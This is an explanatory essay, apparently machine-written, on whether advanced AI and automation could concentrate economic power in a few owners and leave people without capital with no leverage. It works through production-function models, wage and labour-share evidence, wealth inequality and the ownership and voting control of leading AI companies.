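# Economic power concentration under advanced AI, and whether people without capital could resist

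## The argument that people without capital would have no leverage

Economic power concentration under advanced AI is the possibility that a small group will own or direct most of what an economy produces because AI and robots do the work that people used to do. Economists have long studied how machines change wages and employment, but the worry about bargaining power is newer. Most people own little, but employers, armies and governments need them, which gives them some say in how others treat them. If machines can do nearly all work, these institutions may no longer need most people, who would then lose that leverage.

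Capital means everything productive other than human work: land, buildings, machines, computer chips, robots and software, along with claims on these, such as company shares. Labour is human work, mental or physical. Capital owners hold enough capital to live on and to direct production. People without capital live by selling their work and own little or nothing that an automated economy would pay for. This group includes a well-paid lawyer with a car and a few months' savings. Leverage is the bargaining power that comes from being able to make another party worse off by refusing to cooperate or by causing disruption.

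The argument assumes that AI systems obey whoever controls them. It sets aside the danger that systems will pursue goals of their own, which much writing on AI risk concerns, and leaves a question about power among humans. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, phrases this question as "who controls those who control the AI". Obedience is itself a risk, because soldiers and clerks have sometimes refused orders and a fully obedient machine never would. The assumption also leaves open who the controller is, because the shareholder of a robot company and the official who can send troops into its data centre may be different people.

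### Power and its extreme concentration

In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs (2026) define power as an actor's ability to secure the outcomes it favours, "including over the resistance of others". They borrow from the sociologist Max Weber, who defined power as the probability that someone in a social relationship can carry out their own will despite resistance. The part about resistance matters most, since someone who lives comfortably only because nobody has objected yet does not have much power in this sense.

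Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts, and a case must meet all of them:

- AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
- The group uses that power to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The disempowerment becomes structurally entrenched, so that the new order reinforces itself and nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

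A company that grows enormously rich from AI meets the first condition but perhaps not the others. A dictator who rules through AI surveillance but could fall to a coup next year does not meet the third.

The argument about people without capital mainly concerns entrenchment. Stead and Hobbs list "human redundancy" among the mechanisms that could make disempowerment permanent. People have kept a stake in the structures they live under because those structures needed their labour, spending, military service and cooperation in governing. Automation could undermine each of these needs. Stead and Hobbs also list a ruler who no longer depends on generals and senior officials, and a lead in AI that no rival can close.

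### Unequal income, poverty and powerlessness

People often confuse poverty, inequality and a lack of political power, though each can exist without the others. *Extreme power concentration*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, opens with a figure for each. More than 800 million people get by on under $3 a day. The world's three richest men together own about $1 trillion, and nearly six billion people live in countries that do not hold free and fair elections.

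A fast-growing economy could end poverty while inequality rose sharply, if the poorest gained a little and the owners gained a great deal. People can also be well fed and still have no power. *The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) quotes a comparison by Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog of Oman and Equatorial Guinea, two states that live on natural resources. Each drew slightly more than $8,000 per head from those resources between 1995 and 2014, and in each the same autocrat had ruled since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths of young children fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell from 263 to 109. The two populations fared very differently, though neither could vote its ruler out. However, Eibl and Hertog think that what such rulers spend on their people reflects how threatened they feel, so Omanis may have had more leverage than the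 lack of a vote suggests.

A monthly payment to every citizen, usually called a universal basic income, would relieve poverty and narrow the gap in incomes, but it would not change who holds power if whoever pays can stop paying. Drago and Laine expect the best default outcome to be a richer and more unequal Norway, in which income from AI flows to everyone as oil income does now, and everyone lives well. Even then, someone without much capital would have no chance of affecting the wider world. Dario Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) also treats economic concentration of power as a separate problem from job losses and inequality.

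### The argument in six premises

Different writers stress different parts of the argument. Put together, it runs as follows:

1. Machines replace labour: they do nearly all the work for which people now earn wages, and do it more cheaply.
2. A small group owns the machines, and goes on owning them.
3. Everyone else cannot live by trading among themselves.
4. They have no labour to withhold, because nobody needs it.
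5. Elections and law do not hold once the leverage behind them is gone.
6. They cannot win by force.

Therefore their fate depends on the goodwill of others.

This is an argument by elimination. People who lose their wages might still own something, trade with one another, strike, vote or fight, and the premises rule out these options in turn. The argument fails if even one option still works for most people. If the six premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six were true would be about 26 per cent. But the premises tend to be true or false together, which raises that chance. For example, if machines can replace a factory's workers, they can probably replace a good many soldiers too.

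The claim about labour is stronger than the familiar one that machines destroy jobs, as the online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* (2023) explains. Industrial capital has been a multiplier that makes one person's work worth that of hundreds or thousands, but "a thousand times zero is zero", so an owner with no workers had nothing. The essay supposes machines that need no workers, in which case the multiplication no longer applies.

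The argument depends on ownership as much as on technology. If everyone owned a decent share of the machines, the end of wages would matter far less, because everyone could live on income from their share. The argument also needs its claim about trade, because people whom owners do not hire could seemingly still hire each other. That separate economy would need land, energy and materials, and according to the argument, its members could not get enough of them.

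Workers can withhold labour because they object to a project, as well as to demand better pay. 80,000 Hours point out that the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, employed 130,000 people at its peak, and that Amazon takes 1.5 million people to run. Anyone who leads an undertaking on that scale has to convince many people that it is good, or at least acceptable, but with an AI workforce they would not have to convince anyone.

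The claim about elections and law could hold even if both remained in place. 80,000 Hours notes that governments today have a selfish reason to look after citizens, because healthier and happier people produce more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies supplied nearly all government revenue, most of that reason would disappear, and voters would have to rely on officials to keep respecting election results.

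Revolts have usually succeeded through defections rather than by outshooting the army. A crowd grows until some soldiers hesitate to fire on people who may include their neighbours. Other soldiers then expect the regime to fall and change sides, which brings it down. Obedient machines would not hesitate or change sides. Since soldiers and police are workers too, this is the argument about labour applied to force.

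The argument concludes only that people without capital could not compel owners to be kind. It does not predict that owners will be cruel or that anyone will starve. It also relies on an unstated assumption, beyond the six premises, that owners will not fall out so badly that one faction needs popular support and has to offer something for it.

### How the argument developed

Peter Frase's *Four Futures* (2011) made an early version of this argument from the left. It extrapolates automation until the problem of managing labour goes away, then considers what kinds of society could follow. The worst, which Frase calls "exterminism", combines hierarchy with scarcity. A New Statesman review of his later book of the same name quotes his central fear, that automation makes "the great mass of people superfluous" to the ruling elite. In this scenario, scarcity makes the poor a burden because the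 rich want the space and resources for themselves.

The economist Noah Smith argued in *The Robot Lords and the end of People Power* (2014) that cheap guns had given ordinary people a military value which autonomous drones would take away. His version for the news site Quartz, *Drones will cause an upheaval of society*, adds that even Stalin and Mao had to win popular support, while a ruler with robot armies would not. Smith thought the usual answer to mass unemployment, taxing the rich to pay the poor, would fail because the rich would have the army. People already worried that the richest 1 per cent would one day no longer need the other 99 per cent, but he found it more frightening that the rich might no longer fear them either. He ends by picturing owners in walled settlements with robot servants and guards. The people outside cannot farm or mine because machines guard the farms and mines,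 and their best hope is to attract an owner's attention with some rare talent.

In *The future of war is the future of society* (2025), Smith called his earlier forecast about drones "utterly vindicated". That judgement covered only the weapons. He went on to discuss how states must reorganise to fight one another, and did not return to the part of the original about the Robot Lords.

*The benevolence of the butcher* gave a less violent and, in a way, bleaker version of the argument. Its title comes from Adam Smith's remark that we expect our dinner from the butcher's regard for his own interest, not from his benevolence. Markets have spread wealth because making other people better off was a good way to get rich. In the paper's scenario, about 10,000 people (an illustrative number) own all the artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do whatever a human mind can, and all the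 robots that match human bodies. These owners trade the goods their machines make among themselves and leave everyone else to fend for themselves. They don't have to hate or attack the rest, because they lose nothing by ignoring them. Strikes would give people no leverage because no one wants their labour, and if they revolted, they would face robots that feel no sympathy for them.

The same essay discusses a proposal from Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to tax capital and pay everyone a basic income. The essay argues that this would still leave people relying on the butcher's benevolence. Giving everyone shares would not be enough either, since shares are "just pieces of paper" if a handful of people control access to the AI. A literal share of control might work, such as a piece of a cryptographic key without which no one could give the AI an order. The essayist admits not knowing how to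 build such a scheme, which would have to stop one person from freezing a whole country while still letting thousands acting together exert real power.

Rudolf Laine argued in December 2024 that AI which replaces labour would make capital matter more than ever and remove most people's main source of power. He and Luke Drago later developed this into a theory of incentives. They argue that powerful actors such as states and companies care about ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can affect who stays in power through votes or credible threats. A state builds schools partly because educated workers pay more tax, but a state that lives on revenue from AI companies gets no such return. Drago and Laine call this the intelligence curse, after the "resource curse" of countries where oil or minerals fund the government and rulers neglect the population. They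 write that people would at best live on charity from the powerful, and at worst be unable to earn enough to stay alive, with no one stepping in to help. They do not think this is inevitable, and much of their work proposes ways to prevent it.

Carvalho, an economist at Oxford, made an academic version of the argument in January 2025. He writes that financial capital, skills and labour have depended on one another throughout history. Once AI and humanoid robots break that dependence, he argues, elites have a reason to unwind public education and other twentieth-century reforms, and no reason to support a basic income. He is more cautious than most about the odds, and calls the scenario a "tail risk", an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. But he is gloomier about the economy than those who imagine owners presiding over vast growth. He thinks output could shrink dramatically if machines replaced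 people, and he sees the closest precedent in what colonialism did to indigenous societies.

By January 2026 Amodei, who runs the leading AI company Anthropic, had taken up the concern. He writes that democracy ultimately rests on the idea that the economy cannot operate without the population as a whole, and that its implicit social contract may stop working if that ceases to be true. In his version, a small group becomes so rich that it effectively controls policy, while ordinary citizens have no economic leverage to respond with. This version does not involve robot armies, and he discusses coercion by governments separately. He worries that the shift is already starting. If he is right, the influence of the very rich is growing faster than that of voters even while the economy still needs nearly all of those voters to work.

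## When machines replace labour instead of assisting it

The argument assumes that machines will do nearly all paid work, and do it more cheaply than people can. Machines have spread for more than two centuries without that result. They took over particular jobs, often painfully, but wages rose over the long run and most adults still have work. Economists have a fairly good explanation of why the next machines might be different. Earlier machines were of little use without people to run them, so people became more valuable as machines multiplied.

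### Why more capital has raised wages

In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel illustrate this with hammers. A worker with two hands gets little from a third hammer. If owners keep making hammers while the number of workers stays the same, each hammer earns its owner less, and each worker, now better equipped, produces and earns more.

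Whether capital owners gain as a group depends on how fast the return on each unit of capital falls as they accumulate more. Trammell and Patel imagine a few people who own all the oases in a desert. Any one of them can get richer by digging another oasis, which lowers the price of water slightly. If they all dig until the desert becomes a swamp, they have far more water to sell but earn less in total, because the price has fallen by more than the quantity has risen. Everyone who drinks the water benefits from the lower price.

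National income divides into a capital share, which goes to owners as profit, interest and rent, and a labour share, which goes to workers. Capital and labour are gross complements if accumulating capital lowers the capital share, as in the swamp, and gross substitutes if it raises that share.

### The CES production function

Economists often model this with the constant elasticity of substitution (CES) production function:

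Y = [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]^(1/r)

Y is output, K is capital and L is labour. The number a, between 0 and 1, sets the weight of capital in production, and r sets how easily capital and labour can replace each other. The elasticity of substitution, 1/(1 − r), measures how strongly firms respond to prices. If wages rise by 10 per cent relative to the cost of machines, and firms then use 20 per cent more machines per worker, the elasticity is 2.

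If competition pays each machine and each worker what they add to output, the capital share is:

aK^r / [aK^r + (1 − a)L^r]

When the elasticity is below 1, r is negative, so K^r shrinks as capital grows and the capital share falls. When the elasticity is above 1, r is positive and the share rises. At exactly 1, the share equals a, regardless of how much capital there is.

If a is 1/3 and the economy has one unit each of capital and labour, output is 1 and owners receive 33 per cent of it. Suppose capital then grows tenfold while labour stays the same. With an elasticity of 0.5, r is −1, so the capital term is 1/3 × 1/10, or 0.033, and the labour term is 0.667. The capital share falls to 0.033 divided by 0.7, or about 5 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, r is 0.5, the capital term is 1/3 × 3.16, or 1.05, and the capital share rises to about 61 per cent.

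| Elasticity of substitution | Output after capital grows tenfold | Capital share | Wage compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.43 | 5% | 2.04 times |
| 1 | 2.15 | 33% | 2.15 times |
| 2 | 2.96 | 61% | 1.72 times |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.00 | 83% | unchanged |

If capital grows tenfold and the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour is 0.5, the total income of capital owners falls by about 80 per cent. With an elasticity of 2, the labour share drops from 67 to 39 per cent, but the wage rises by 72 per cent because output almost triples. If capital grew ten-thousandfold at that same elasticity, the labour share would be just 2 per cent and the wage would be 34 times what it was. Workers can therefore become much richer even if the labour share collapses.

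Wages can fall in more detailed models. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), workers and AI share tasks and also use ordinary equipment. More AI lowers the labour share once the elasticity of substitution between AI and workers exceeds 1, but it lowers the wage only once that elasticity passes about 3. Above that level, AI substitutes for workers so closely that it mostly crowds them out. A new technology can also hurt workers by moving tasks from people to machines. In the CES formula, that would change *a*, which the example holds fixed.

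### Piketty and the evidence on the past

Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow from one generation to the next, because the rich save more and earn higher returns, until a war or some other shock interrupts the process. This can widen income gaps indefinitely only if capital's share of income rises as capital accumulates, which requires capital and labour to be gross substitutes. Trammell and Patel think Piketty was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future.

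A lot of evidence suggests that capital has not easily replaced labour in the past. The capital share in developed countries has stayed between 20 and 40 per cent, even as the stock of capital grew enormously. This stability would be a coincidence if machines could easily replace workers, but it is what one would expect if production needs both, just as spending on left shoes keeps pace with spending on right shoes. Trammell and Patel also cite a review by Knoblach and colleagues of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies published between 1961 and 2017, which found robust evidence, at least for the United States, that capital does not easily substitute for labour.

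Other evidence also suggests that capital has needed workers. Among countries with similar technology, those with more capital per worker tend to have smaller capital shares. Inventors have mostly tried to save labour, which suggests that labour was the scarcer input. Growth in the most advanced economies has also been roughly steady. If capital could have produced output without workers, accumulating more of it would have sustained growth by itself, and each improvement in technology could have made growth permanently faster.

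Piketty's main evidence on this point comes from Britain and France in the mid-twentieth century. Both had less capital relative to output than they had before or have now, and capital's share of income fell, whereas complementarity implies that it should have risen. Trammell and Patel reply that governments regulated capital unusually heavily in those years. They also cite the economist Matthew Rognlie, who excluded housing, corrected for depreciation and changing prices, and found that the capital stock and the capital share had moved in opposite directions.

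The case against Piketty seems strong for the period it covers, but all the evidence comes from machines that needed operators. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) treats the size of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour as contested, and adds that it may not be a stable property of an economy. The historical estimates are a good reason to think that more of the old kind of capital would not make workers unnecessary, but they cannot rule out that a new kind would.

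### What full automation would change

Under full automation, machines can do every task that production needs, so human labour no longer limits output, even if some people still work. Robots could then build, run and repair other robots, and owners who accumulated them would not run short of labour. As robots multiplied, the return on each would fall much less than if production still needed human labour, and Trammell and Patel expect the capital share to approach 100 per cent.

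By this standard, nothing has yet been completely automated, as Trammell pointed out when Patel interviewed him and the economist Alex Imas in June 2026 (*Economics of AGI episode w Alex Imas and Phil Trammell*). A factory may have almost no workers, but people made its machines, mined its metals and drove its deliveries. When labour along the whole supply chain is counted, capital receives only about half of what Americans spend on US computers and electronics. Full automation would raise capital's share to 100 per cent for at least some goods, which has never happened.

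Automation that stops just short of replacing all labour could have the opposite effect. If AI made everything cheap except the work in a few essential jobs that still needed people, demand for those people would soar and labour's share of income could rise. They would also have a lot of leverage, because the economy could not run without them. Workers could therefore be better off in an economy that is 95 per cent automated than they are today, even though a fully automated economy might not need them.

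### Restrepo's cap on wages

In *We Won't be Missed* (2025), the Yale economist Pascual Restrepo models what would happen to wages if machines replaced labour instead of assisting it. In his model, either people or computers can do any kind of work, and each kind takes a certain amount of computing. Restrepo assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, meaning that the amount of computing required for every kind of work is finite, and that the world's supply of computing keeps growing without limit.

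Restrepo separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which can stay at a fixed level without limiting the rest of the economy. If bottleneck work does not expand, its price rises without limit. Likely examples are producing food and energy, maintaining infrastructure and advancing science. Supplementary work might include crafts, hospitality and, Restrepo suggests, academic economics. Because computing grows and the number of people does not, leaving any bottleneck to people alone would eventually constrain the whole economy. Computers therefore end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them.

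If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes:

Y = A(Q + H)

Q is the supply of computing, H is the amount of computing needed to replace all human labour, and A is the output per unit of computing. People and machines used to multiply each other's output, but in this equation their contributions are added, so output is still AQ if H falls to zero.

The equation also determines the wage. Suppose that replacing an hour of a bookkeeper's work takes computing that could otherwise produce $30 worth of goods. An employer would pay the bookkeeper at most $30 for that hour, and this limit would stay the same even if the economy grew a hundredfold. Supplementary work that only people do pays even less than the computing needed to replace them would cost, because otherwise someone would automate it.

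The labour share is H/(Q + H), which falls towards zero. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations per second, and that the world's computers could eventually reach 10^54. Ten billion brains would add at most 10^28 to that. But the labour share need not collapse immediately. Restrepo puts the capacity of existing computers at about 10^21, equal to only 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Computing could therefore stay scarce for some time after AGI arrives, unless AI needs far less of it than a brain does.

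Restrepo also shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI. If a small cross-section of workers moved to a zone without AGI and produced things in the old way, they would earn their old wages. A competitive economy already employs people where they add most to output, so these workers must add, and earn, at least as much outside the zone. The proof covers only total wages, so particular groups could still lose badly. It also assumes that computing and labour are the only scarce inputs, and is weaker if the zone has to compete with AI companies for land or energy.

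Another problem is that the equation includes no cost for adding people to production. Patel suggested in the interview that companies will design their operations around AI systems that think thousands of times faster than people and communicate in ways people cannot follow. Trammell agreed that a human in such a process might slow production or make the whole product worse. An employer would then save nothing by hiring that person, even at a wage far below the cost of computing.

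If computing power is scarce, firms automate gradually and total wages rise throughout the transition. If it is plentiful and firms are only waiting for better algorithms, a group's pay drops suddenly when AI masters the last task its members could do.

Good pay would not give workers leverage in this economy. Restrepo notes that today, "if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse", whereas after AGI nobody would miss us. In his model, owners would lose only the labour share of output in a general strike, and that share approaches zero.

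### Whether capital could keep accumulating

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) doubts that the labour share would fall close to zero. In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, he accepts that AI may make capital a substitute for labour and that the capital share may rise substantially. But he considers a rise from 30 to 70 per cent very different from a rise to 100 per cent, which would require capital to grow forever relative to labour.

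Albrecht treats this as a question of supply and demand. Firms want more capital as long as the next machine adds enough to output. Savers provide it only if the return covers depreciation and also rewards them for waiting, which might take 3 to 5 per cent a year. If the return falls below that total, accumulation stops. Fast progress in AI raises the required return because next year's chips reduce the value of this year's. Albrecht thinks cutting-edge hardware could plausibly lose 30 per cent of its value a year. Investors would then permanently need an annual return of about 33 per cent.

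In the CES example, the outcome depends heavily on these numbers. With an elasticity of 2 and a at 1/3, the return on capital never falls below 1/9, or about 11 per cent, however much capital there is. Capital grows without limit if depreciation and impatience together come to 8 per cent a year, but at 13 per cent it stops growing when capital's share of income reaches about 85 per cent.

This dispute is hard to settle because nobody has measured the return on robots that build robots. Trammell and Patel expect interest rates many times higher than 5 per cent under full automation, which might exceed even Albrecht's threshold. Obsolescence may also matter less than it seems, because if a chip loses value when a better one costs the same, replacing the work it did also becomes cheaper. Albrecht's stronger objection is that Trammell and Patel skip a long period before full automation in which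 labour still matters.

That period matters even more for workers' leverage than for their pay. With an elasticity of 0.5, an economy without workers produces nothing, but with an elasticity of 2 it still produces an amount that depends on its stock of capital. In that second case, if everyone stopped work, output would fall by about 62 per cent at a capital share of 61 per cent, about 27 per cent at a share of 85 per cent, and about 4 per cent at a share of 98 per cent. If Albrecht is right and accumulation stops somewhere in the middle, workers could still do owners serious damage by stopping work together.

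### Demand for human-made services

People may also want some things because a human provides them. Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, calls this part of the economy the relational sector, and expects workers to move into it as they once moved from farms to factories and offices. He includes doctors as well as ballet dancers. AI might handle a doctor's paperwork, insurance claims and diagnosis, but the doctor will still have a job if patients will pay extra to hear the results from a person.

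Imas has some experimental evidence for this taste. Fortune (2026) reported that he and Kristof Madarasz found people would pay roughly twice as much for the same good when they learned that the sellers would exclude a random group from buying it. In later work with Graelin Mandel, the premium shrank sharply when AI had helped to make the product, because people assumed that anyone could make more. In another experiment, which Imas described in Patel's interview, people paid real money for an art print. When only one copy existed, they valued a human-made print much more highly than an AI-made one. When there were 500 copies, the human-made print lost much of its value, while the AI-made print kept its value.

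These results show that the preference exists, but not what fraction of their income people would spend on it once everything else was cheap. Imas says the data to answer this do not exist yet.

Trammell doesn't expect spending to shift to human services, though he accepts that it could. He imagines an economist in medieval Mongolia who assumes that once people have all the horses, yogurt and yurts they want, they will spend the rest of their money on singers. Instead, people invented thousands of new things to buy, and the share spent on singers stayed negligible. Trammell also expects the people who never tire of capital to save the most and so, in the long run, to own most of the wealth and decide what the economy makes.

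The evidence from computing is so far mixed on whether people tire of what machines produce. The number of transistors has grown more than a trillionfold, yet the share of the economy spent on computing has fallen, because each additional transistor was worth so much less. But Patel noted in June 2026 that renting an Nvidia H100 AI chip cost more than it had three years earlier, even though better chips had come out since. AI has apparently created new uses for computing faster than chipmakers could supply the chips.

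Even if Imas is right, relational work is a better source of income than of leverage. Most of it would count as supplementary in Restrepo's terms. If baristas and therapists went on strike, their customers would be unhappy, but the power stations and robot factories would keep running. The exception might be work that the law reserves for humans, such as judging or legislating, though Trammell expects those rules to be temporary.

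### Robots may take longer than software

The premise covers physical work as well as office work. Restrepo assumes that computers will be able to control whatever machinery a job requires, and counts computing and energy together as one resource. The assumption is reasonable for the long run, but it leaves out the time needed to build the machinery. Robots need factories, motors, batteries and repairs, so a company can't add them in seconds the way it can copy software.

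If AI automates office work first, physical labour becomes the bottleneck, and people who can install cables or look after patients may earn much higher wages for a while. Former office workers would compete for the same jobs, which would hold down pay in those that take little time to learn.

US factories show little sign so far of replacing workers with machines. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), manufacturing output per hour fell by 0.1 per cent over the year to the third quarter of 2026, while hours worked rose by 0.9 per cent. Since late 2019, manufacturing productivity has grown by only 0.3 per cent a year, compared with 2.3 per cent for nonfarm business, although the bureau measures output differently in the two. These figures don't show that physical work can't be automated, but they suggest a delay that may be long, and workers would keep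 some leverage while it lasted.

### The US labour market in late 2026

The US labour share was 52.7 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the Bureau of Labor Statistics began the series in 1947. It had stayed between about 60 and 65 per cent from the Second World War until early this century, according to Reuters' *Fed's Barr* (2026). On a different measure, pay and benefits were 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, while corporate profits took a record share. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) noted that 2026 was on track to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half of that income.

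The labour share began to fall long before companies had much AI to use, and the size of the fall is disputed. Imas cites a paper by Atkinson which finds that, with consistent accounting over the years, the labour share has not fallen at all. Rognlie attributes much of the measured rise in the capital share to housing and to companies charging more above their costs, neither of which requires machines to replace workers. Wages also rose slightly while the labour share fell over the year to the third quarter of 2026, with hourly pay up 0.7 per cent after inflation and output per hour up 2.4 per cent.

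US employers announced 617,189 job cuts in the first ten months of 2026 and attributed about a fifth of them to AI, according to the Taiwanese news report *聯準會：AI 投資推升經濟成長 恐加劇美國財富不均* (方, 2026). The 121,401 cuts attributed to AI were more than double the 54,836 in all of 2025. But October had only 1,265, the lowest monthly figure of the year. Employers' explanations are also unreliable, because a company may prefer to present ordinary cost-cutting as a sign that it is keeping up with AI. Imas worries that some firms may even cut staff they need in order to give that impression.

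Employment had not collapsed by late 2026. Imas said in June that the employment rate among people of prime working age had been higher only in 2000, although Prior (2026), in *Workers' Share Of U.S. Income Hits 1929 Low*, called the November jobs figures a shock. Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr said in November that there had been "relatively little displacement", Reuters reported, though he saw signs that AI was replacing younger and less experienced workers in some sectors. Hours worked in nonfarm business were 0.2 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier.

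## How ownership of AI production concentrates, and whether it lasts

The argument's second premise is that a small group owns the machines and will keep owning them. Most American households own some assets, but for most of them, automation would make few of those assets more productive.

### Wealth and share ownership in the United States

The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. About a quarter of Americans own no more than they owe, and 42 per cent held no shares in 2022. The United States is more unequal than other developed countries, but wealth has been much more concentrated than income in every time and place on record.

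Trammell and Patel found no direct estimate of the Gini coefficient for shares, so they worked one out from what American households held in 2023:

| Households, ranked by wealth | Portion of all publicly traded shares held by households |
|---|---|
| Wealthiest 1% | 54% |
| Next 9% | 39% |
| Next 40% | 6% |
| Poorest 50% | 1% |

If the households within each group held equal amounts, the coefficient would be 0.90. The real figure is probably higher, because holdings within the top 1 per cent are likely to be very unequal too.

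If wages disappeared and every kind of capital paid the same return, incomes would be as unequal as wealth is now, with a Gini coefficient of about 0.75. The highest national Gini coefficient on record for income is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. But some kinds of capital would gain far more from automation than others, and people with little wealth mostly hold the kinds that would gain less.

For the poorest half of Americans, about half of that wealth is real estate, usually the home they live in. A cheap house in Kansas City plays no part in making robots, chips or energy, and the very rich, who might compete for the world's most beautiful beaches, would not want it. Its price mostly reflects the building, which slowly wears out, or the convenience of living near other people, which Trammell and Patel expect to matter less. Land might become valuable if solar panels and robot factories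 start to cover the countryside, but a house comes with very little of it. The median US house costs $411,000, which would buy more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. Owning a house without a mortgage would still save people rent, which would matter a lot if they had no wage, but it would not pay for food or electricity.

The companies that build and use the machines would gain the most. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could therefore settle at about 0.95, even if everyone then saved the same fraction of their income and earned the same return. They do not expect it to settle, because people will probably keep saving different fractions and earning different returns.

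### How the gap would keep growing

The rich have tended to save a larger fraction of their income than the poor, though economists disagree about why. After full automation, when almost all income would come from capital, anyone who kept saving a larger fraction than others would grow richer relative to them, almost regardless of their reason for saving.

Large fortunes also tend to earn higher returns. Some investments carry fixed costs, such as research or legal work, that are worth paying only for a large investment. Piketty found that the largest American university endowments earned unusually high returns between 1980 and 2010, and that returns rose with the size of the endowment. He thought this was because bigger funds could hire better managers and choose from a wider range of investments.

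Small differences add up over time. The table shows the wealth of two households over 50 years with no wages, taxes or bad luck. One starts with $100,000 and the other with $100 million, 1,000 times as much.

| Returns and saving | Smaller fortune after 50 years | Larger fortune after 50 years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both earn 5% and reinvest all of it | $1.1 million | $1.1 billion | 1,000 |
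| Smaller earns 5%, larger earns 7%, both reinvest all of it | $1.1 million | $2.9 billion | 2,570 |
| Smaller earns 5% and reinvests half, larger earns 7% and reinvests 90% | $340,000 | $2.1 billion | 6,170 |

With returns ten times as high, at 50 and 70 per cent, the ratio would reach about 3,500 within a decade even if both households reinvested everything. In today's economy the smaller household would also earn wages, which would probably matter far more to it than the $5,000 a year from its savings. Those wages tend to rise as the rich accumulate capital, which counteracts the growth in inequality, but full automation would remove this effect.

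Not everyone expects returns to differ. In *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World*, Scott Alexander discusses a scenario from Laine's 2024 essay in which everyone has roughly equally good AI investment advisers and so earns the same return. The economy might then grow very quickly while the distribution of wealth did not change, as in the first row of the table. Trammell and Patel agree that investing skill would stop mattering, but think some of the best investments would still be open only to the rich.

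Those investments are mostly in private companies. Much of each year's growth comes from small new firms that expand very fast, and while they are private, only their founders, early employees and large investors can share in that growth. Private firms held 8 per cent of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19 per cent now. The usual explanation is that more of a company's value now lies in its technology and less in its equipment. Outsiders find technology hard to value, and a company that explains it in public may let competitors copy it. Large investors can afford to investigate, so they will pay more for a stake than the public would.

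Extreme inequality could reinforce this trend. Companies accept the expense of a stock market listing because it lets them raise money from many more people, but if a handful of people held nearly all the wealth, few companies would bother to list. Trammell and Patel allow that AI could also narrow the gap in returns between rich and poor, by making technology easier to value or small savings easier to pool. They doubt that it would close the gap completely, and nobody seems to expect the poor to earn higher returns than the rich.

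Founding companies has been the main source of new fortunes, and so of turnover among the rich. Under full automation, AI would found the companies, and its owners would receive the gains that now go to founders. A child's wealth would depend on how much wealth the parents had per child and how much of it they passed on. Knowledge, upbringing and talent would no longer help anyone catch up. Charitable foundations could also come to own a large share of the economy. US foundations generally have to spend at least 5 per cent of their assets each year, but that would barely slow their growth if returns were many times higher.

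Poor countries would face a similar problem. For about 75 years the world's poorest countries have on average grown faster than the richest, because imported machines and know-how could make their many workers far more productive. The economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz point out that this source of growth would stop working once machines can easily replace labour. Each country's income per person would then stay roughly proportional to the capital per person it started with. Some countries could still live on natural resources, as the Gulf states do by using their oil to attract data centres. But natural resources bring in only about 5 per cent of world income, and foreigners own many of those in poor countries, including about half in South Africa. The premise about ownership is therefore stronger for the world than for the United States. Someone without capital in a poor country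 might live under a government with hardly any automated industry to tax.

### Who controls the leading AI companies

Trammell and Patel complained in December 2025 that the sultan of Oman could invest in the AI company xAI but an ordinary American's retirement account could not. That changed within months. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, raised $75 billion in a stock market listing in June 2026, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Anthropic's listing was the largest in history, and its market value briefly exceeded $2 trillion on the first day. Google and Meta had already been public for years.

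OpenAI is the main exception. It filed confidentially for a listing in June, as Deccan Chronicle reported in *OpenAI Files Confidential SEC Paperwork for IPO* (2026). In August its chief financial officer told staff it would go public in 2027, or sooner if growth held up, according to Dina's *OpenAI will go public in 2027, or sooner, its CFO says* (2026).

These listings weaken the claim that only insiders can own AI companies, but they have not spread ownership very far. Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each, between 6 and 7 per cent of the company (Anthropic, 2026). It set aside up to a fifth of the offering for retail investors, ordinary people who invest their own savings (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*). That is at most 225 million shares, fewer than the roughly 240 million that each of Anthropic's seven co-founders owns. The founders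 have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their stakes.

Far fewer people control Anthropic than own it. A company belonging to the seven founders holds a single special share, which pays no dividends but carries 50.1 per cent of the vote on nearly everything shareholders decide (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Ordinary shareholders split the other 49.9 per cent and, according to the filing, "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. If no majority of the founders agrees on how to use the special share, its votes split in the same proportions as those of the ordinary shares.

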